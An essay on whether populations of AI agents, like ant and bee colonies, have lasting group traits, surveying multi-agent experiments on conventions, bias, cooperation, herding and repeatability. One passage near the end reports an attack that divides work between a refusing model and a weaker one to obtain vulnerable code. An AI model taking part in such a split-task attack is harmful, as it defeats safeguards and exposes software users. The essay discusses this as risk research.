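Whether measuring the group adds information depends on how its members' behavior combines. Neumann and Pinter-Wollman tested mixed groups of Argentine ants, which spent about as long near an enemy's scent as we would expect from averaging the two types of ant. Japyassú and colleagues have a point in this case, because someone who knew a group's composition would learn little more from its aggression score. The score could still help predict how the group will fare, but "a group with many aggressive ants" would describe the group just as well.

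In Cook and colleagues' honeybee study, mixed colonies preferred a familiar feeder as strongly as colonies with only one of the two selected types, so averaging the two types' preferences would have given the wrong prediction. Researchers could have found this preference only by testing the whole colony or using a good model of how the bees recruit one another.

Japyassú and colleagues would still attribute many such cases to the workers, saying that lasting differences in how quickly colonies form a trail reflect a combination of individual personalities, however complicated. That is too broad, because two colonies with identical workers could form trails at different speeds if one had more ants or a better-connected nest. And when the combination is complicated, the way the workers interact is part of the explanation.

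### An older word for the same idea

Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who studied human personality, already had a word for the personality of a group, *syntality*. Merriam-Webster defines it as the inferred tendencies of a group acting as a group, which correspond to personality in an individual.

*The Dimensions of Syntality in Small Groups* (Cattell, Saunders and Stice, 1953) used factor analysis to look for the main ways in which groups of people differ. Scharf and colleagues applied the same method to ant colonies almost 60 years later.

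"Syntality" has the advantage of not suggesting a single mind. It would not end the argument, though, because its definitions also differ on whether a group's trait must be more than the sum of its members' traits. Merriam-Webster requires only that the group act as a group. In the *syntalité* entry of the Quebec government's online dictionary of terms, De Landsheere says that a group's syntality is more than the sum of its members' characteristics. By that standard, the honeybees' preference for a familiar feeder would count, but the Argentine ants' aggression probably would not.

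## Do groups of AI agents behave in ways that single agents do not?

Groups of AI agents sometimes behave in ways that the same agents do not when tested alone. Some populations of language models have settled on a shared word, favouring particular words that single agents did not prefer. But nearly all the experiments compare groups with single agents, or groups set up in one way with groups set up in another. No published study appears to have measured whether some groups of AI agents differ from others in lasting ways.

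A group effect differs from a stable group trait. Bees in pairs sting less readily than bees alone, and this would be a group effect even if every pair behaved identically. A stable group trait requires some groups to differ consistently from others across repeated tests, which repeatability measures.

### How the naming game works

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies populations of 24 agents playing the naming game, a model of how a community comes to share a word. All the agents in a population use the same language model. In each interaction, a program picks two agents at random and shows each a list of permitted names, usually single letters, in random order. Each agent chooses one without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. The program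 then adds the result to each agent's memory, which holds its last five interactions.

The instructions describe a two-player game and tell each agent to maximise its own score. They don't mention a population, and nothing rewards the whole population for agreeing.

If one agent picks Q and its partner picks M in their first interaction, both lose points. In tests of the model Llama 3.1, agents then switched to their partner's letter at least 95% of the time. When both picked M, each picked M again 99% of the time. A letter that happens to be common early on therefore produces more matches and spreads until the whole population uses it.

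Populations of all four models the researchers tested came to share a single letter out of ten. Llama 3 populations also did so when they had 200 agents, or when they could choose from all 26 letters.

### A preference that single agents lacked

Ashery and colleagues measured single agents' preferences by recording the first choice of agents with empty memories, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each other model. When the only options were Q and M, no model had a statistically significant preference. The researchers then ran 40 populations of each model.

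| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Populations settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The Llama populations clearly favoured M. The evidence that the Claude populations had a preference is weak, because 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about one time in 12.

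The preference arises because agents don't treat the two letters alike once they have some experience. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent picks M while its partner picks Q, then switches to Q and meets a partner who picks M. In its third interaction, it picks M 85% of the time. If we swap the letters throughout this history, it picks Q only 45% of the time. Such differences make M slightly more common by the third interaction, and successful matches then reinforce that lead.

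*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, cites the experiment as evidence that interaction can create collective order that doesn't come from the members' own dispositions. This is true of the agents' first choices. But the uneven response to past failures is also a disposition of each agent. Researchers can measure it by giving a single agent different memories, but they would miss it if they tested agents only with empty ones.

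### Do identical populations end up alike?

The 40 Claude populations started from the same configuration, yet 26 settled on one letter and 14 on the other. This difference would probably have lasted. In separate runs, Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and let them keep playing. Populations of every model except Llama 3.1 kept whichever letter they started with. Agents remember only five interactions, so a population can keep a convention after every agent has lost its record of how the convention began.

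This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a lasting difference between groups, but the researchers did not retest the 40 populations. A preference for one letter is also a very narrow trait, and nothing shows that the populations using M differed from those using Q in any other way.

Some conventions were easier to overturn than others. The researchers added agents that always used the rival letter and counted how many it took to convert the rest. In Llama 3 populations of 48, one of these agents could overturn agreement on Q. In Llama 2 populations of 24, it took 16 to overturn agreement on M.

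A follow-up paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), shows that population size affects how much chance matters. In a game with two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run with the models themselves. They tested four models on 11 pairs of words, with 1,000 runs for each combination in populations of 24.

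Interaction could create a preference that a single agent lacked, or strengthen or reverse one it had. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more preferred "gay".

60% of populations of three GPT-4o agents settled on the word "African" rather than "White". The share rose to 72% with 10 agents, 98% with 100 and, after rounding, 100% with 1,000. Two populations of three would therefore settle on different words about 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), compared with about 4% for two populations of 100.

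Luck in the first few interactions can decide the outcome in a small population, but it mostly averages out in a large one, where the outcome depends mainly on how the model responds to its memories. The population size at which the outcome stopped depending on chance ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Chance similarly makes small colonies differ from one another more than large ones do, because each colony's workers are a random sample.

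Large populations can still differ if they use different models. Qwen and Phi populations of 24 favoured "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. This difference between configurations is reliable, but it doesn't show that a particular population keeps its habits, because each simulation stopped once the agents agreed.

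### Agents copy the behaviour they have seen

An agent's record of what others have done can also determine whether it favours its own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) usually put eight agents into a society of two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested the agents one at a time, letting them keep some or all of the points. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's member minus the points it gave to the other group's.

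The study covered 15 OpenAI models and 3 Claude models. It included about 4,400 societies in total, with four to eight for each comparison. In the baseline, an agent saw the group names but had no record of earlier rounds. The names alone produced about 2 points of favouritism on most of the OpenAI models. The record of ten rounds added about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To find out why, Chen replaced the real records with invented ones. When the record showed each group favouring itself, agents favoured their own group. When it showed everyone dividing the points evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all fifteen OpenAI models also favoured the other group. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed and had no fixed tendency to favour their own side.

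GPT-6 Astra, for example, divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in societies where the agents played real rounds. Its agents had started by dividing the points evenly, so they had seen only even divisions. When Chen instead gave it an invented record of groups favouring themselves, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. Societies of the same model might develop different lasting habits if their first rounds differed, but Chen did not test this.

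An invented record works as well, so an agent doesn't need to have belonged to a real group to behave this way. The group matters because its members' actions normally create the record. The prompt's wording also matters, at least for weaker models. Rewriting it in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to about zero.

Some of Chen's later experiments did test the same agents several times, up to 20 rounds after the original ten, to track how they responded to events such as mistreatment by their own group. But Chen averaged the results for each model across its societies, so they don't show whether the societies with the most favouritism early on still had the most later.

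### One agent's persona can change the group's decisions

In many systems, one agent makes the final decision. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents, most of which, including the chair, used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The researchers generated the opening reports on each case once and reused them in every run, so that only the instructions to the chair and deputy changed. The main experiment had 240 runs, three for each combination of case and chair type.

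| Chair's persona | Chose to operate at once | Cases where all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The department's decisions agreed more often from run to run when the chair was autocratic or avoidant, mainly because these chairs gave nearly the same answer to every case. An autocratic chair chose to operate at once in 56 of 60 runs. If it had ignored the cases and chosen at random with that probability, it would have chosen to operate in three out of three runs 81% of the time ((56/60)³). Agreement corrected for chance did not rise with either persona.

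In another 120 runs, the chair received only a description of its personality, with no instructions on how to behave. Autocratic chairs still chose to operate at once in 77.5% of runs, compared with 15% for avoidant chairs.

The departments therefore differed consistently across cases. In 13 of the 20 cases, autocratic departments were more likely to operate at once than those without a persona, and they were less likely in none. But the researchers created this difference between configurations by changing the instructions to two agents. They did not give the same reports to a chair working alone, so we can't tell how much the discussion contributed. Each run also started afresh, so no department could develop habits of its own.

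### Memory can reduce cooperation

In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) put 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents into a two-dimensional space where they could move and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two agents that cooperated each gained 1 point before an adjustment for distance, and two that defected each lost 1. If only one defected, it gained 2 and the other lost 2. The agents also had randomly assigned personality scores.

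Agents cooperated 90% of the time when they had no memory of earlier games, 26% when they could remember their last game with each neighbour, and 8% when they could remember the last three. Each figure is an average of ten runs of 500 steps. Cooperation fell less among agents without assigned personalities, from 96% with no memory to 51% with memory of three games. This test used three runs for each memory length.

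The agents' written reasons for their choices suggest an explanation. Agents with longer memories wrote more negatively about the past, even in the first 30 steps, before the populations had settled into their later behaviour. An agent that remembers a defection may defect in response, giving its neighbour a reason to do the same.

The study had no single-agent baseline because the game needs at least two players. Hishiki and colleagues report how much cooperation fluctuated within each population over time, but not how much populations with the same memory length differed from one another. Calculating repeatability requires both. The differences between populations may have been small. Each personality score had a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the averages of random populations of 100 would typically differ from the overall mean by about 0.016.

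Deliberate changes in group composition can have larger effects. *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulated crowds in which agents could see and hear their neighbours' reactions. Whether an ambiguous alarm led to panic depended on the mix of assigned personalities and on the model used. As with the surgical chairs, the experimenter created these differences through the agents' instructions.

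### Is the group more than a set of separate agents?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests this with a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

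The game is hard for agents that all respond in the same way. Suppose the target is 60 and each of the ten agents guesses 5, for a total of 50. If they all add 2, the total rises to 70, and if they all then subtract 2, it goes back to 50. They would reach the target if five added 2 and the others stayed at 5.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. To look for coordination, Riedl measured synergy, meaning information that the agents' guesses provide together but not separately. For example, if a light is on only when its two switches are in different positions, the position of one switch gives no information about the light, but the positions of both show whether it is on.

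One of Riedl's measures was:

S = I(group error now; group error next) − the sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; group error next)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. The group error is the difference between the total and the target. A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when we add up their contributions.

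After correction for small-sample bias, synergy was above zero under all three sets of instructions. Agents also developed more distinct roles when they had personas, and still more distinct ones when they had to think about one another. But the three kinds of group succeeded about equally often. Synergy predicted success only when the agents' guesses also contained overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as a sign that they were working towards the same goal.

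*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of test for claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. But the test is better suited to detecting synergy across many groups than in any one of them. Only about 3.5% of Riedl's groups individually had a P value below 0.05, and an accurate test would give that result for about 5% of groups even if none of them had synergy. The evidence comes from combining the groups, so it doesn't show which ones were more synergistic. Each group also played only one game.

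Riedl compared the groups' guesses with shuffled versions of the same guesses, in which the connections between agents or between rounds were broken, but did not compare the groups' success with that of a single agent. Groups running on three other models, Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, showed similar evidence of synergy, while those running on the smaller Llama 8B largely failed to coordinate.

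### Teams are not always better than their members

Changing how agents behave doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, asked agents to classify passages from online mathematics tutoring. Two agents discussed each passage, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. They used six open models in 18 configurations and compared more than 77,000 decisions with those of human experts. Giving the agents different personas delayed agreement in four of the six models, but single agents were at least as accurate as the teams in most conditions.

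One reason may be that agents in a discussion give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted a formula for diminishing returns to 44 combinations of model, task and way of working together. In its simplest form, the number of independent agents that a team is worth is:

effective size = N / (1 + c × (N − 1))

A team of N agents equals N / (1 + c(N − 1)) independent agents, where c measures how much the agents duplicate one another. For Qwen2.5-7B agents debating hard multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85. Ten agents therefore equaled 10 / (1 + 0.85 × 9), or about 1.16 independent agents, and a team of any size could equal at most 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18.

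*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30 and found that how well a team does depends on the task. Some tasks require averaging many estimates, while others require recognising the one correct answer in a discussion. The paper also cites a finding that teams of language models can do worse than their best member.

Discussion can also shift a group's opinions. *GILCID* (2026) reports that groups of agents show something like human groupthink, including pressure to conform and a tendency for some views to go unspoken. The effects depended on the task, the size of the group and its authority. These results are further evidence of a group effect, but they don't establish that some groups are consistently more prone to groupthink than others.

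### Has anyone measured lasting differences between groups?

None of the experiments in the table calculated repeatability for groups.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared groups with | Did they test the same group again? |
|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Single agents with no memory | No, but separate populations kept their conventions |
| Flint and colleagues | Single agents with no memory | No, runs ended once agents agreed |
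| Chen | Agents with no record of earlier rounds | Sometimes, but only averages across societies |
| Bai and colleagues | Departments whose chair had no persona | No, each run started afresh |
| Hishiki and colleagues | Populations with other memory lengths | Followed each population for 500 steps |
| Riedl | Shuffled data and groups with other instructions | No, one game per group |
| Borchers and colleagues | Single agents | No, a new discussion for each passage |

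If an experimenter runs the same configuration several times and the agents start each run with empty memories, each run tests a new group. The results show how reliably the configuration produces a behaviour, but not whether a group keeps the habits it has developed.

*Superminds Test* (2026) describes a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues in which groups of people that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor predicted how well the groups performed across a variety of tasks. This factor depended more on the members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on their individual ability.

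Similar tests exist for single AI agents. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) requires a feature of an agent's behaviour to have a reliability of at least 0.70, a correlation of at least 0.30 across tasks, and at least 10% of its variation coming from differences between models. Most of the features it measured varied too little between models to come close to the last requirement.

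## When would it make sense to attribute a trait to a population of AI agents?

It would make sense to attribute a trait to a population of AI agents if it differed from comparable populations in repeated tests, and if this difference helped predict its behaviour better than tests of single agents could. Even then, the trait may belong to the configuration, meaning the models, instructions, tools, memory and communication rules the population started with. For example, if every team with a certain set of instructions is cautious, caution is a property of the design. It takes much more evidence to show that caution is a trait of one team, because that team must be consistently more cautious than others with the same instructions.

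### What the evidence would have to show

Anyone who tests a population in January and again in March has to know whether it is still the same population. An ant colony remains the same colony as its workers die, because the queen and nest remain and new workers join before the old ones are gone. A population of agents has similar continuity if its members keep their memories, or if newcomers read the records that earlier members left. Restarting it with empty memories and records creates a new population.

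Many AI systems have no such history. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) sorts systems built on language models into six levels. At the lowest level, a model answers each prompt with no memory of the previous one. At the two highest, agents coordinate and learn from one another, and may share a memory. Groups like these are the most likely to develop habits of their own.

The tests also have to show that the team is doing more than repeating a recent answer. If a team refuses a request on Monday and finds that refusal in its records on Tuesday, a second refusal shows only that it can look up its earlier answer. New requests of the same kind, spread over weeks, would be a better test.

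AI agents are in one way easier to test than ants, because a tester can copy them. An ant colony may get used to a test, but testing copies of agents can't affect the originals. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents communicate freely on three simulated social platforms. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memories. At 11 points over 65 hours, the researchers copied every agent's complete state and tested the copies elsewhere.

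The copies still have to come from different points in the population's life. To measure a group trait, the tester would also have to copy the whole population and let the copied agents interact with each other. Alisch and colleagues tested their copies one at a time.

We should also be able to learn something from the group's score that we couldn't learn from its members' scores. Suppose ten agents review changes to a company's software, and each rejects 30% of risky changes when tested alone. A single objection is enough to block a change. If the agents judged independently, the team would block 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of risky changes, so we would learn nothing new from a team score of 97%. If the team blocked only 60%, the agents would be influencing one another. If another team with the same configuration consistently blocked 80%, we could discover the difference only by testing the teams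 themselves.

### The design or the particular population?

In another invented example, a company runs many such teams in several configurations. Every month it gives each team 50 new risky changes and counts how many the team rejects. The variation in these scores has three sources.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between configurations | 3 |
| Lasting differences between teams started from the same configuration | 1 |
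| Changes in a team's score from month to month | 4 |

If the company pools all its teams, lasting differences account for 3 + 1 = 4 of the total variance of 8, so repeatability is 0.5. Among teams with the same configuration, only the variance of 1 reflects lasting differences, so repeatability is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

The figure of 0.5 mostly reflects differences between configurations, which account for three quarters of the lasting variation, so it is useful for choosing which configuration to run. The figure of 0.2 measures how far teams with the same configuration differ from each other, which matters when deciding which of two such teams to trust. Four monthly tests would be enough to compare teams across the whole company with a reliability of 0.8, but comparing teams within one configuration equally reliably would take 16.

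As with colonies, the pooled figure depends on the sample. If the company used only nearly identical configurations, the figure would be close to 0.2.

To separate the three sources of variance, the company would have to test several teams of each configuration, and test each team several times. If it had only one team per configuration, it could not tell the effect of the configuration from the effect of the team's own history. If it tested several teams only once each, it would find a variance of 5 between teams with the same configuration, but could not tell that only 1 of that 5 came from lasting differences between them.

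*ODD+LLM* (2026) is a proposed standard for describing simulations with language-model agents. Under it, researchers would report how many times they repeated a simulation, the unit over which they calculated the variance, and whether the behaviour was stable over time. Readers could then tell whether a published figure describes a design or a particular population.

### Populations that started alike

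Alisch and colleagues ran their 50-agent world ten times from the same starting point. They took 37 measures of the whole world, such as how clustered its network of contacts was, and 32 were stable from run to run. Changing the model or the set of personas altered the networks markedly.

This is good evidence that a configuration can have reliable properties, but it suggests that the ten populations had few, if any, traits of their own, since they differed little on most measures.

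Even the agents' choice of partners depended partly on the starting point. In every run, most pairs of agents stopped talking to each other and a few became regular partners. Pairs that became regular partners in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as expected from the number of partners each agent had. Alisch and colleagues have found this only with their main combination of model and personas.

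*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that populations with the same configuration can diverge widely. Each agent picked four titles from a list of 48 new AI-written songs, read the lyrics and chose which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the experiment had one population of 1,440 agents that chose independently, and 16 populations of 720 agents each that could see how many recommendations each song had already received. In half of these 16 populations, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

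Random halves of the population favoured almost the same songs when agents chose independently, but parallel worlds running the same model favoured different songs when agents could see earlier recommendations. In all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. Tests of isolated agents could not have shown which songs a particular world would favour. On average, worlds running reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged less.

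The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. The configuration may determine how strongly a population concentrates on a few favourites, while early chance determines which ones. A team's caution could follow either pattern. Teams would probably be similarly cautious if their caution came mainly from the instructions, but they could diverge if agents treated early approvals as precedents.

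Hashemi and colleagues did not give their worlds a second set of songs. Their results therefore show that a world can keep preferring particular songs, but not that some worlds have a general taste that would carry over to new songs.

### Erasing memories and replacing members

If two teams with the same configuration kept getting different scores, the company could find out why by changing one thing at a time. It could first erase all their memories and shared records and restart both teams several times. If the difference disappeared, it had come from the teams' histories. If the same team were stricter after every restart, the configurations were probably not identical. One team might be running a newer version of the model.

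Erasing only the agents' private memories would show whether the shared records were enough to preserve the difference. The company could also replace the agents one by one with new copies that have empty memories. A team that stayed strict after all its original members were gone would resemble a harvester ant colony that forages in the same way after its workers have died. Switching the agents to a different model would show whether the habit depended on the original model.

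Alisch and colleagues did something similar with individual agents, giving some another agent's memories and others another agent's persona. Across 20 pairs, either change moved an agent's test results about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. Memory can therefore carry a lasting difference, at least between individuals. But all 20 pairs included the same agent, which had a strongly authoritarian persona, and a less extreme persona might have had less effect. The equivalent test for a group would be to swap all the memories and records of two populations.

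Such experiments are worthwhile because populations in different states can look identical in their behaviour, as *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out. One team might reject risky changes because its instructions require it, and another because its members have come to expect objections from one another. Their scores might differ only after someone replaced half the members of each team.

### Why a personality questionnaire is not enough

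Giving every agent a personality questionnaire and averaging the answers would be quicker, but it would describe the agents and not what they do together. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, show what such a survey can measure. They repeated a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. Those ratings had revealed six dimensions of personality, known as the HEXACO model. For the repeat, Mercer and colleagues had GPT-4 write 310 short character biographies and then answer as each character.

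The answers formed a coherent pattern, but the most reliable version had ten dimensions instead of six. The pattern also depended on the biographies. The dimension for honesty disappeared with a second set, in which most of the characters had professional jobs and only mild faults.

The choice of model also affected how strongly the characters' adjective ratings correlated with their answers to a separate 100-item questionnaire. The average strength of the correlation was 0.76 when GPT-4 answered the questionnaire and 0.75 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but only 0.22 with the much smaller Llama 3.2.

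The 310 characters never interacted, so they were a population only in the way survey respondents are. Ten agents that each describe themselves as patient might still turn a small disagreement into a long dispute. A group can also be less aggressive than its members seem when tested alone, as with honeybees, where pairs sting less often than tests of single bees would suggest.

Mercer and colleagues did not test whether the ratings predicted even an individual agent's behaviour. They conclude that ascribing genuine personality traits to language models is not meaningful, because the models' answers reflect stereotypes in the training text. That is a good reason to distrust what agents report about themselves, but it is not an objection to measuring what a team does, such as how many risky changes it rejects.

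### How agent populations differ from colonies

The agents in a population are often copies of one model, but this does not rule out a group trait. Clonal ants are almost genetically identical and still come to behave differently. Ant colonies differ partly because they start with different workers, whereas two populations of agents with exactly the same configuration can diverge only through chance events and their consequences.

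The way members are replaced is a more serious difference. A colony replaces its workers gradually, usually with daughters of the same queen, while an operator can replace every agent overnight with a different model. We could still call the result the same population if the records continued, but it might no longer have a trait measured before the change. Testers should therefore decide in advance which changes would make it a different population. For example, a claim that a team is cautious might still apply if its agents are gradually replaced by copies of the same model, but not if the model changes.

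An operator can also reset a population of agents by restoring it from a saved copy or erasing its history, whereas a colony can't return to the state it was in last spring. A trait that depends on history lasts only as long as the operator preserves that history. If a company clears its agents' memories every night, its teams' lasting traits can come only from their configuration.

Shared records can help a population of agents keep a trait, somewhat as a nest does for an ant colony. In the song experiment, each agent acted only once and remembered nothing, but a world's preferences lasted because the counts did. Testers have to say whether they count the record as part of the population, though it doesn't matter that it is digital. Black harvester ants changed how they responded to food and disturbance when they moved to another nest, and agents may also change when they lose their files.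 If they do, the trait belongs to the agents and their records together.

Populations of agents also don't undergo selection comparable to that on colonies. They don't produce daughter populations, although people may copy configurations that work well and abandon others. They can still have traits, since randomly assembled shoals of fish can differ consistently without any selection between shoals. But without comparable selection, we have fewer ways to explain those traits. A biologist can ask whether caution helped a harvester ant colony produce more daughter colonies, but an agent team's caution may have arisen by chance in its first week.

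### What testing whole populations could reveal

The main practical argument for attributing traits to groups is that tests of single models may miss risks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will increasingly interact.

One of their examples combines a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who divided the work between them succeeded 43% of the time. This shows that two models can do together what neither readily does alone, but it is not evidence of a lasting trait, because the attacker directed the work.

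Measuring lasting differences between populations would help developers decide what to test. If teams with the same configuration stay alike, developers can test a few before release to learn about the rest. If they drift apart, a team that has been running for six months may behave differently from those tested, and someone will have to keep testing it.

Testing the whole group would be especially useful when nobody knows how all the agents are configured. For example, agents from several companies may interact in a market while each company keeps its agents' instructions secret. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to coordinate their safety tests in such cases, and that commercial secrecy could prevent this. An outside observer could still measure how the whole market responds to a shock.

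### Would the configuration explain everything?

The strongest reason not to attribute a trait to a population of agents is that the population's configuration may explain its behavior. If every team given certain instructions is reckless, calling one of them a reckless team draws attention away from the instructions that need changing. This is true even when the group behaves differently from its members.

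Suppose three agents are deciding whether to release a program. They should approve the release only if the code works and the licence allows it. One agent thinks both conditions hold, one thinks only the code works, and one thinks only the licence allows it. Two of the three would therefore reject the release. But if the group votes on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one, and the group approves the release. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, cites formal results showing that a group's judgement on a question need not follow from its members' judgements on that question.

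Asking each agent about the release would give the wrong prediction, but we don't need a group trait to explain the outcome. The voting rule is part of the configuration, and any team with the same rule and opinions would approve the release. A trait of a particular population must be something the configuration doesn't determine, such as which songs a world comes to favour.

### Traits without minds

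The word "personality" may also lead people to imagine that a population has feelings or intentions. List sets a higher standard for treating a group as an agent. The group must represent both how things are and how it would like them to be, and it must be able to act on these representations. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street don't meet this standard, but List argues that firms and states do, because we can't explain their behaviour well without attributing beliefs and goals to them.

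List compares AI systems with organisations such as companies and does not discuss groups of AI agents, but the same standard could apply to them. A team that consistently rejects more changes than other teams has a lasting trait, whether or not it has goals. To show that it also has goals, we would need evidence that they explain something the trait does not, such as the team finding new ways to block a change after its usual method stopped working.

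Hammond and colleagues use a similar test, attributing a goal to a group only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. We can predict what a termite colony will do by assuming its goal is to build a mound, even if it would be unreasonable to attribute that goal to a single termite. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such collective agency among agents based on language models.

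The safest wording describes the behaviour and the comparison, for example "this team approved more risky changes than nine others with the same configuration, in each of six monthly tests". Unlike "this team is reckless", it doesn't imply a motive.

### Who is responsible?

Attributing a trait to a population could also obscure the responsibility of the people who built or ran it. List describes a similar problem with companies. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Theorists of group agency often respond that we should hold the company itself responsible.

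That solution would be hard to apply to a population of agents. A court can fine a company or withdraw its permits, but a group of agents will usually have no money or permits of its own. List identifies three roles that can make people responsible for an AI system's actions: operating it, authorising its use and designing it. All three exist for a population of agents too, although different companies may fill them.

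List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or if someone has agreed to take on liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, since there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer liability can fill a gap in liability only if there are already separate grounds for holding a group responsible.

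Measuring a trait could also make responsibility clearer. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and that developers and users may escape it if they could not reasonably have expected the harm. If a company's monthly tests showed that a team kept approving risky changes, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have expected the next one.
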